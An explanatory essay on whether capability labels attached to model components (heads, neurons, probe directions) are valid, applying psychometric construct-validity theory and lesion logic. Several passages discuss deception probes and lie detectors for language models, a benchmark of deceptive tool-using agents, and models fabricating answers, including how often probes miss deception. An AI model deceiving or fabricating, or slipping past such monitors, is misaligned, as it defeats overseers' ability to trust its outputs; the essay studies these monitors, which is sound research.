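# Construct validity of capability labels attached to model components

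## What it means to label part of a model with a capability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers in this field often find a part of a model that matters for some purpose and give it a name, such as "induction head", "safety neuron" or "refusal direction". A *component* is any part that can be named this way, whether it is a single neuron, a whole block of a layer, a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, or a set of these. A *capability label* is a name for what the component does or represents. Other people then rely on the label when they monitor a model through the component or try to delete an ability by deleting the component. Both uses fail if the label is wrong.

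People use capability labels to assert different things about a model's components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls a handful of components "math heads" because switching them off steeply lowers accuracy on mathematics tests but barely changes accuracy on unrelated tests. Someone who uses the label this way asserts that the model depends on these heads for mathematics much more than for unrelated tasks. They do not assert that the heads carry out the calculation, because the model did poorly when the researchers kept the math heads and switched off most of the others.

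A "deception probe" is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and returns a score for whether the model is deceiving someone. The label means only that the score rises with deception; the model might behave the same way without the signal. The meaning of "deception" also varies between studies. A common definition of an AI lie is a statement that the AI believes to be false. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count as a lie anything that contradicts the model's consistent answer as a default assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther who would sincerely disagree. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, find deception so varied that they recommend separate probes for different kinds.

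### The parts that receive labels

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the *residual stream*. Every part of a layer reads from this stream and adds its own output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

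$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step has added its output. Apart from a rescaling step that the formula omits, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. This is why it makes sense to speak of deleting one part's contribution: the researcher drops a term from a sum. The later parts then receive a changed input, though, and may respond in ways that they never did in the intact model.

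The attention step consists of several *attention heads* that run in parallel. Each head computes how much weight one token position should give to others, and moves information between positions accordingly. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears often in this literature, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. The *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back. Each entry of the longer vector is called a *neuron*.

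Neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so many researchers label *directions* instead. A direction is a fixed vector $\phi$ in the activation space, and the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it. A *learned feature* is one of many directions produced by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each activation from a few of those directions. A *circuit* is a set of components and their connections that researchers hold jointly responsible for some behaviour.

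A model's architecture determines its heads and neurons, so everyone who examines the same model finds the same ones. Researchers have to select a direction from an unlimited number of possibilities, even in a small model like Gemma 2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The direction therefore reflects their choices of data and method even before they label it.

### Four ways of attaching a label

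**Probing.** A researcher collects activations at one layer and token position for inputs whose category is known, such as honest and deceptive replies, and fits a classifier to them. The classifier is usually linear, with a score of the form $w^\top h + b$. Its accuracy on held-out examples measures the property's *decodability*. The researcher observes only an association between activations and human-assigned categories.

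The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient, but it can overstate how well a probe works at any particular threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by tool-using AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of positive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

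To ablate a head, a researcher sets its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and runs the test again. Bair and colleagues measure the importance of a head $h$ for a task $T$ as the loss of accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$, where $M$ is the full model. Researchers can also ablate a direction $w$ by replacing each activation vector $x$ with $x - \frac{x^\top w}{\|w\|^2}w$, which removes the component along $w$ and leaves the rest unchanged. When $w$ comes from a probe, this procedure is called amnesic probing.

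In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on an altered input, saves the component's activation, and inserts it, instead of a zero, into the run on the original input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that the altered input largely defines the task. For example, the model may have to supply "Mary" in a sentence where John gives an apple to Mary. If the altered version swaps a name for a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random one, which differs from how it produces the right name in the first place. In both ablation and patching, the researcher directly observes a change in one chosen output measure, on one set of prompts, under one kind of replacement.

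In **steering**, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction, $\alpha \cdot d$, to the residual stream while the model writes, and looks at how the text changes. Adding a large enough multiple of any direction changes the text, so random directions of equal length serve as a control. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct away from fabrication on a small set of prompts where it had fabricated answers. Two directions built from deception data turned 97% and 86% of the fabrications into honest replies, while random directions still turned 35%.

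**Reading the top inputs.** In the last method, someone collects the passages that most activate a component, looks for what they share, and writes a description, without using a classifier or an intervention. Increasingly, a language model reads the passages instead. A good description predicts which new passages will activate the component. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a prediction distinguishes activating contexts from others but doesn't confirm that the component has any causal role.

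### A ladder of claims

The four methods support claims of quite different strength, and the short names that end up in titles and abstracts rarely show which claim their users have in mind. For a component $S$, the claims run as follows:

1. The property can be *read* from $S$: a classifier predicts it from the activations.
2. The model *uses* it: changing what $S$ carries about the property changes the output accordingly.
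3. The capability *needs* $S$: without $S$, performance collapses.
4. $S$ is *enough*: performance survives when everything outside $S$ takes neutral values.
5. $S$ is *specific*: removing it harms this capability much more than others.
6. $S$ is the *seat* of the capability: it does work that belongs to this capability, so that the capability depends on it and other capabilities largely do not.

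The claims are ordered by ambition, but each claim doesn't necessarily include all the earlier ones. A component can be needed without being enough, as the math heads are, or enough without being needed, if the model has a backup that takes over. The seat claim requires the component to be needed for, and specific to, the capability itself as well as the test used as a proxy for it. It does not require claim 4, since hardly any component could do its work with the rest of the network disabled.

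The step from claim 1 to claim 2 has a parallel in the philosophy of representation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Only the first condition corresponds to reading. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. People don't use that information to navigate, so the map does not represent the ink.

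Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about things that do not exist ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and about matched things that do. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. One learned feature was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, so "unknown-entity feature" would be a natural label. The model still fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. If this signal controlled whether the model declined to answer, strengthening it should have produced more refusals, but amplifying the feature up to fifty times produced none. Steering along the difference between the two groups' average activations, which also separated them perfectly, made fabrication more frequent. A third direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, cut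 fabrication to about 40%.

These failures don't prove that the model doesn't use the signal, because later layers may use it in a way the push doesn't affect. But they show that claim 2 was unsupported despite a perfect score on claim 1. In a contrasting case from the same study, a single direction distinguished two output formats (JSON with and without code fences). Adding that direction switched one format to the other on every query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

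Most cases probably lie between these two. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into learned features and ablated them in groups. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false outputs, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When the researchers selected features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Some of the information this probe picked up therefore affected the model's answers, but the probe's accuracy did not show which part.

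Steering a behavior does not require being able to detect it reliably with a probe. In Luikham's experiments, a probe at the last token of the prompt could barely detect that an uninstructed deception was coming (AUROC 0.604), yet directions taken from that position were the most effective for steering. The two measurements come from different layers, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

Switching off one early head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's score on mathematics tests by 81 points, which is ample evidence that the model needs the head for mathematics. But it also lowered the score on code by 63 points, so the head's role is not specific to mathematics.

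Joshi and colleagues tie these steps to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates claims about association, claims about intervention, and counterfactual claims about a single case. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. If activations at a layer predict refusal, we can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes whether the model refuses, we can say that they affect refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result is enough to call them *the* refusal mechanism or to expect the same effect on a new kind of attack.

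### Tasks, behaviours, concepts and capabilities

So far "capability" has stood for several different things. A *task* is a dataset with a scoring rule. The arithmetic task in MIB consists of about 75,000 addition and subtraction queries on numbers of at most two digits, with six sentence templates. A *behaviour* is something the model does in its output, such as refusing, or writing "38" after "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". A *concept in the input* is a piece of information that recurs across texts, such as the fact that a passage contains numbers. A *capability* is an ability that should show up across many tasks, including ones nobody has written yet. If we say a model can add, we expect it to handle new numbers, new wordings and sums that appear within a story.

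Researchers often deliberately treat a capability and the task or dataset used to test it as the same thing. Barez and colleagues note that in one major line of circuit research the capability of interest "is defined as a dataset of queries that exercise it", and Bair and colleagues use "task" and "capability" interchangeably. This is harmless as a working convention, since an experiment needs a dataset, but it becomes a problem when the conclusion names the capability instead of the dataset. For example, a neuron that is active whenever digits appear responds to a concept in the input, but calling it an arithmetic neuron makes a claim about an ability. A neuron that recognised dates and telephone numbers would respond in much the same way to a dataset of sums. Similarly, "deception feature" could refer to a feature that responds to text about deceiving or to one that is active when the model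 itself is deceiving.

### The two inferences behind a label

Every capability label therefore rests on two inferences. The first is from task scores to a capability. Linguists frame this problem as a distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) traces how critics have used this distinction to argue that language models capture patterns of usage but not the underlying competence.

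Tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, show how hard it is to infer a capability from a test score. In one classic story, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed such tests in their original form but failed many when the experimenter, Ullman, made the bag transparent. These failures suggested that the original scores measured memory for familiar stories. In later work, however, many of the errors disappeared once the prompt stated that a person can see through a transparent bag. Neither the high score nor the low one was enough to determine whether the model had the ability.

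The second inference is from measurements on a component to its role in the capability. It depends on choices that the label omits, including the layer, token position, replacement value and output measure. It also requires ruling out other explanations. Suppose activations at some layer predict refusal. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may encode a different concept that influences both those activations and the refusal, in which case the labelled layer could have no causal role in the refusal.

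Either inference can fail even when the other is sound. Bair and colleagues tested two smaller Llama models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ablating a single head reduced the score to chance, about 25%, and left general language performance intact. The same ablation also reduced the score to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in a very similar format. The researchers suggest that the head serves multiple-choice knowledge questions, whatever their subject. The WMDP score did depend on the head, so the mistake in calling it a "hazardous-knowledge head" would have been to treat that score as a measure of hazardous knowledge.

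## Construct validity and the predictions a label commits us to

Psychologists faced the problem with the "hazardous-knowledge head" long before language models existed. They wanted to measure anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, and they had to explain why a test score should count as a measure of one such property rather than another. A property that people infer from several kinds of observation is a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a measurement as a measurement of the named construct. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), by two members of that committee, set out the theory that later accounts build on or reject.

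### Measuring a property that has no criterion

Some tests need no such theory. An employer might ask applicants to arrange blocks only to predict how well they will do the job. If the scores correlate with later job performance, the test serves that purpose, because job performance is a *criterion*, a measure that everyone concerned accepts as what they want to know.

Many properties have no criterion to check a test against. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid. The psychologist could compare the test with a psychiatrist's ratings of the same patients. The psychiatrist rates one patient as rigid even though he didn't count the dots, explaining that the man was easygoing but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots,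 and any measure used to check the psychiatrist would raise the same question. Capability labels have a similar problem. The closest thing to a criterion for an arithmetic head is the model's score on arithmetic problems, which is another test score that needs interpretation.

Cronbach and Meehl replace the single criterion with many predictions. In their main hypothetical example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation can be used to forecast sweating without interpreting what X measures. But it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imagined findings. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how badly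 painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which counts against the ambition interpretation.

The positive correlations are *convergent evidence*, agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same construct. The near-zero ones are a first step towards *discriminant evidence*, which shows that a measure does not track a different construct once researchers hold the intended one fixed. (Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske put both kinds into a single table in 1959.)

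### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws around a construct a *nomological network*. These laws, which may be strict rules or loose statistical tendencies, link constructs, such as anxiety, and observables, such as sweat, test scores and diagnoses. A law may connect two observables (students who sweat over failing psychology also sweat over failing mathematics), a construct and an observable (anxious people sweat more under threat), or two constructs. A construct may be linked to observables only indirectly, but some chain of laws must connect it to at least one.

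The network also gives the construct its meaning. Explaining what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Psychologists know only some of these laws, so their concept of anxiety remains vague. Cronbach and Meehl accept this vagueness, but they require anyone who claims to have validated a test to state the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Similarly, two teams that disagree about whether a model lies when it plays a flat-earther could agree on every score from a probe and still disagree about whether the probe detects deception.

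A measure can become more trustworthy than the observations that first justified it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings agreed roughly with what felt hot or cold. Then the readings proved more regular than touch (samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading), and kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. When touch and a thermometer disagree, we now trust the thermometer. A probe trained on human labels could in principle become more trustworthy than those labels, but only through regularities or explanations that the labels did not supply.

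An interpretation of a test gains more support from varied predictions than from similar ones, which add little. Psychologists built one personality scale to identify psychopathic patients. Researchers later found high scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high-school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. No simple description of behaviour covers all these groups, yet Cronbach and Meehl expected any clinician familiar with the scale to guess each result. Each successful prediction relies on a different part of the network, so a rival interpretation has to predict them all.

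Construct validity comes in degrees, and correlations can sometimes set bounds on it. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Two measures with correlation $r$ share $r^2$ of their variance, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then creativity accounts for at most 84% of the variation and, tentatively, at least 36%.

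### When a prediction fails

Suppose that students with high scores on X had not sweated when threatened with failure. X might not measure anxiety, the theory that anxious people sweat under threat might be wrong, or the experiment might have been flawed because the students didn't believe the threat. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A prediction follows from a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, so if the prediction fails, we learn only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

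Cronbach and Meehl advise doubting whichever part has the least independent support. A researcher should drop the test if a lot of varied evidence supports the theory of anxiety, but change the theory if the test has an excellent record. Anyone who changes the theory then has to gather new data, preferably before publishing, because a theory can always be adjusted to fit the results that contradicted the earlier version. The same applies to anyone who saves the test by changing how it is scored.

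### Validating an interpretation

By the 1990s many theorists no longer treated construct validity as one type of validity among several. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) includes all the older types in it. For Messick, validity is a property of the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, and every kind of evidence contributes to one overall judgment, including evidence about the social consequences of using the test.

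Messick names two threats to any measurement. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A researcher who labels heads "arithmetic" after testing only two-digit addition runs this risk. *Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something other than the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a history exam because of its long passages, or too easy, as when the wording of a question gives away the answer. The WMDP head is an example of the second threat, because the model needed it for multiple-choice knowledge questions in general.

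Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader ability that American mathematics teachers had written into their standards. Similarly, if a head helps a model parse word problems, whether that counts for or against the label "mathematics head" depends on what the researcher meant by mathematics.

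Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks for an explicit argument, whereas Messick asks for an overall judgment. In Kane's approach, the validator lists the inferences that lead from a test response to a conclusion or decision, lists the assumptions behind each, and then tests those assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to this framework, describes four inferences. For a deception probe, scoring would turn an activation into a number. Generalisation would take the score on the tested prompts as typical of prompts of that kind. Extrapolation would extend the conclusion to real deployments, and implications would lead to an action, such as blocking a reply.

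Kane adds that more ambitious claims need more support, so the evidence required increases from "a probe can read this property here" to "this is the seat of the capability". Evidence for an interpretation also doesn't automatically justify a use. For example, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has near-perfect ranking but misses many cases.

### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this way of thinking. They argue that validity requires the attribute to be real and differences in it to cause differences in the test's results. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes them as treating validity as a property of instruments, whereas Messick treats it as a property of inferences. The causal view has immediate appeal. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand,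 and it would be just as valid if nobody had ever argued that it was.

The fullest version of the objection to networks is in Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, which contains the manuscript of the 2004 article. It relies on the difference between meaning and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning but both refer to Venus. Cronbach and Meehl's network gives "intelligence" only a meaning, namely *whatever* stands in the listed relations. Suppose the network links intelligence to more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour. Too many properties fit that description (years of schooling might), so the network fails to single out intelligence. Physics may have theories precise enough to single out a property, but Borsboom thinks that psychology has at most "nomological sketchwork". It would also be strange if nobody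 could even suppose that IQ tests measure intelligence until someone had completed the network.

Psychology's record supports much of this complaint. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* finds that few researchers use networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *ALIGNS* (2025) acknowledges that the laws Cronbach and Meehl called for remain undiscovered after 70 years, and tries to address this by using a language model to build networks with over 550,000 indicators. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes abandoning the networks and judging psychological theories by how well they explain.

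Borsboom also separates validity, which is a fact about a test, from validation, which is the work of finding out whether a test is valid. This softens the conflict, because a match between predicted and observed relations can be evidence that the attribute exists and causes the scores, even if validity does not consist in that match. Someone who accepts the causal definition can therefore still check a varied set of predictions as one way to validate a test. The objection rules out the idea that passing these checks settles by definition what the test measures.

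### Networks for the capabilities of language models

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares these accounts for language models and favours Cronbach and Meehl's. Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or theory of mind, rather than behave like people who do. Freiesleben grants partial support, in narrow cases such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, for the claim that interpretability research has found capabilities inside models, but sees no robust mapping from internal structures to anything as complex as reasoning. Identifying a capability with the behaviour itself would leave the causal account without causes, because a model's behaviour on theory-of-mind tasks doesn't cause its behaviour on reasoning tasks. Only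 a pattern of correlations would remain, which is roughly what the network account already offers.

Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid these commitments about what exists, but Freiesleben thinks they give too little help in saying what "reasoning" is. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually rest on a network, so his argument-based approach can build on one.

Freiesleben starts building a network for reasoning from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which arranges abilities in three layers: narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor that accounts for the correlations among the capabilities. Researchers would define a reasoning score as a weighted average of task scores, then check across many models whether it behaves as the theory predicts. The score should rise with working memory and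 be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, either the benchmarks or the theory must be revised. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for validating them are immature. But the theory describes human minds, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a language model.

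Freiesleben replies to Borsboom that psychologists had thin networks because they could not test the same people on everything, whereas adding another benchmark for the same models is easy. That answers the shortage of data but does less about the shortage of theory, since somebody still has to say which correlations to expect and why. A longer list of relations can also narrow the candidates without guaranteeing that only one is left.

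The proposal also concerns whole models. Its evidence is correlations across the models on a leaderboard, and these can't show which of one model's 1,024 heads do arithmetic. A component label needs a network whose links are mostly interventions within a single model.

### From benchmark score to capability

Interventions still depend on good benchmarks, because the usual sign that a component matters is a fall in a benchmark score. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. In the review's scheme, a benchmark consists of a *phenomenon* (such as mathematical reasoning), a *task* that stands in for it, and a *metric* that scores the task. Of the articles, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were of a phenomenon whose meaning is disputed. Only 53.4% offered evidence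 that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 articles that they both coded, but the overall picture would hold even with a fair amount of error.

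Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. Its creators attribute the difficulty of the problems to reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Solving them also requires correct arithmetic, which the creators saw as a possible confounder, so they gave their own model a calculator. Models do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, so some of the score probably reflects memory of the published ones.

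Suppose removing a head lowers a model's GSM8K score by 40 points. The head might help the model read the problem, plan the steps, calculate, or recall familiar problems, and each role would warrant a different label. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the subsidiary skills separately. Here, that means testing the model with and without the head on bare sums, on reading questions about the same stories, and on unpublished problems.

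Sampling can mislead in the same way. Bean and colleagues point out that competitions held without calculators, such as the AIME, use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Heads that a researcher finds using such problems might be useless for larger numbers.

### What changes when the object is part of a model

Psychologists rarely get to intervene on the thing they want to measure. In one drastic case that Cronbach and Meehl mention, the psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his mazes but not on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the mazes were therefore a better measure of planfulness. No surgeon could restore the tissue and remove a different piece for comparison. With a language model, a researcher can routinely run the same prompt with and without an attention head, put the head back, remove a random one instead, and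 repeat the comparison on ten thousand other prompts. Earlier runs don't affect later ones through fatigue or memory, whereas people who fill in long questionnaires start to answer from cues in the layout, as *ALIGNS* notes.

This kind of evidence matters in each of the rival theories. Cronbach and Meehl rank retesting after an experimental intervention above retesting people later without one. Messick thinks directly studying the processes behind a response may be the most illuminating evidence. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to concentrate on how an attribute affects a score.

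But intervention alone does not satisfy the causal definition. Ablation can show that a head affects the score on an arithmetic test. The label also implies that the head affects the score *through arithmetic*, and a component can have a huge effect on a score for another reason, as the WMDP head does. For a probe, the causal definition requires the capability or state to be the cause, so differences in whether the model is deceiving someone should cause the differences in the probe's output. A researcher who changes the activation and watches the output learns what the activation affects, but still has to find out what normally produces it.

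The greater difficulty is that researchers have no agreed theory of machine capabilities from which to predict whether a transformer should use the same heads for addition and subtraction, or whether "13 + 25" and "thirteen plus twenty-five" should take the same route through the layers. When an expectation of this kind fails, they can blame either the label or the expectation. They can best guard against this by writing their expectations down before running the experiment. Arithmetic is a good place to start because nobody disputes the right answers.

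### A network for "these heads serve arithmetic"

Suppose a researcher finds a set of heads by ablating heads and measuring accuracy on two-digit addition, then proposes that these heads serve arithmetic in general. To test this, the researcher removes the whole set at once and again measures the drop in accuracy on each task in the list. The researcher compares this drop with the drops from control sets, which contain the same number of heads drawn at random from the same layers. A "large drop" is one that clearly exceeds the drop from almost all control sets, by a margin the researcher fixes in advance. The intact model must do well on every task in the list, since otherwise its accuracy has no room to drop. The last column is left empty for the results of experiments on arithmetic heads.

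| What varies | Prediction | Result that would refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Removing the heads causes a large drop on sums with numbers that played no part in the search for them. | The drop appears only for numbers from the search. | |
| Wording | The drop also appears when the sum is in words or inside a short story. | Only the original format suffers. | |
| Operation | Accuracy on subtraction and multiplication drops as well. | Only addition suffers. | |
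| Near-neighbour tasks | The model can still copy a number from the text, read off a date and continue a list of page numbers. | These tasks suffer about as much as sums do. | |
| Answer format | Questions without numbers, in the same template and with equally short answers, stay nearly intact. | They suffer about as much as sums do. | |
| Errors | Without the heads, the model still answers with a number, but often the wrong one. | It mostly repeats the question or writes something other than a number. | |
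| Transplanted activity | Inserting the heads' activations from one sum into a run on another moves the answer towards that of the first sum. | The answer moves no more than it does with control heads. | |
| Search method | A search that does not rely on ablation finds largely the same heads. | The two sets overlap no more than random sets of their size would. | |
| Training history | In saved copies from earlier in training, the heads start to matter as accuracy on sums rises. | Accuracy reaches its final level while removing the heads still makes no difference. | |
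| Related models | After further training on unrelated text, a model that still adds well still depends on these heads. | It adds equally well without them. | |

Borsboom's objection applies here on a small scale, and it shows why the list has to be varied. Some heads might only carry numerals from the question to the position where the model writes its answer, while later layers do the calculating. Removing these heads would ruin arithmetic with any numbers, in any wording and for any operation, so the first three predictions would come true for carrying heads as well as calculating heads. The copying task separates the two, because a model without its carrying heads should also have trouble repeating a number. The transplant test would not help much, because moving the activations of carrying heads could also shift the answer by giving later layers the first sum's numbers.

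Some failures would only narrow the label. If the model can still subtract and multiply, the researcher can propose "addition heads" instead, and should then test that label on new problems. If copying a number is impaired as much as adding, narrowing the label to one kind of arithmetic would not fix it. A failure on the last row would be hard to interpret, because further training might have moved the arithmetic to other heads without changing what the original heads did in the original model. A separately trained model would provide an even weaker test, since two models may learn to add in different ways.

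The wording prediction could fail for any of Cronbach and Meehl's reasons. If the model can still do sums in stories after the ablation, the heads may respond to the layout of written equations rather than do arithmetic. Or the heads may do arithmetic, but the model may have a second route for sums in stories, in which case the nomological network's assumption of a single route was wrong. Or the stories may have been so familiar that the model could recall the answers, so the experiment didn't test calculation. New stories with unusual numbers would check this last possibility. To separate the other two, the researcher could give the model written equations that require copying instead of calculation. Ablating the heads should impair copying there if they respond to layout, but not if they do arithmetic.

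## What removing or restoring a component can show

Most of the predictions for arithmetic heads involve removing the heads or transplanting their activity. Neurologists long faced a similar question about how much such evidence can support a claim that one component is the seat of a capability. For about a century, their main evidence about what each part of the brain does came from damage caused by strokes, tumours and gunshot wounds, and they made most of the mistakes that researchers can now make when ablating attention heads.

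### Necessity, sufficiency and dissociation

A component is *necessary* for a capability if the capability needs it, and *sufficient* if it is enough to produce the capability. Researchers can test sufficiency by isolating the component, with everything outside it set to neutral values. They can also corrupt the input so that the model fails, restore the component's activations from an intact run, and measure how much performance returns. Isolation is the stricter test because the rest of the network can still contribute after a restoration.

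Researchers look for a *single dissociation* as evidence that a component is specific to a task. This means that removing the component impairs one task but spares another, or impairs it much less. But this pattern can also arise because one task is harder than the other.

Suppose a task is a chain of steps, all of which must succeed, and the intact model gets each step right 99% of the time. Copying a number takes one step. Adding two long numbers takes eight, so the model adds correctly $0.99^8 \approx 92\%$ of the time. A researcher then removes a set of heads, A, which lowers the success rate of every step to 90%, whatever the task. Addition now succeeds $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time.

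| Heads removed | Copying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 92% |
| Set A | 90% | 43% |
| Set B | 60% | 90% |

Addition loses 49 points and copying loses 9, but any eight-step task would have fallen to 43%. A researcher who had only the first two rows might well miss this and call A the "addition heads". Tim Shallice, whose *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988) set out the logic of dissociations, calls this kind of pattern a resource artefact.

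A *double dissociation* adds a second lesion with the opposite pattern. Removing set B badly impairs copying but leaves addition almost intact. General damage can't produce this result, because reducing each step's success rate to 60% would reduce addition's to less than 2%. Copying must therefore depend on something in B that addition doesn't use.

The table supports the claim that B serves copying, but not the claim that A serves addition. General damage still explains the row for A just as well. The double dissociation rules out the idea that both tasks draw on one shared resource in different amounts, but it can occur when only one of the two lesions is selective. To learn about A, the researcher needs a control task as hard as the addition, perhaps reversing eight-letter words, on which the intact model also scores about 92%. If removing A lowers that score to 43% too, "addition heads"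 is the wrong label.

Even if two lesions selectively impair different abilities, those abilities may not belong to separate modules. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged a small neural network that read words aloud through their meanings. Damage to one set of connections harmed abstract words more, and severe damage to another set harmed concrete words more. Both sets were involved in reading both kinds of word, but abstract and concrete words depended on them to different degrees.

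With more than two components, the table becomes a grid. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to applying lesion logic to neural networks, recommends a row for each proposed circuit and a column for each task, with the large drops on the diagonal. Its companion *Case Study* tries to fill in such a grid for perhaps the best-known circuit in the field. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and attributed this ability, called *indirect object identification*, to 26 attention heads. The evidence in the *Case Study* fills one of the grid's twelve cells.

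### Lessons from a microprocessor and from brains

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the logic of lesion studies to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. Then they disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference. Some of the few hundred others stopped only one game when disabled.

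If removing a transistor stops one game from running but not the others, the usual reasoning would label it a "Donkey Kong transistor" or a "Space Invaders transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, and each game happens to use a slightly different selection of them.

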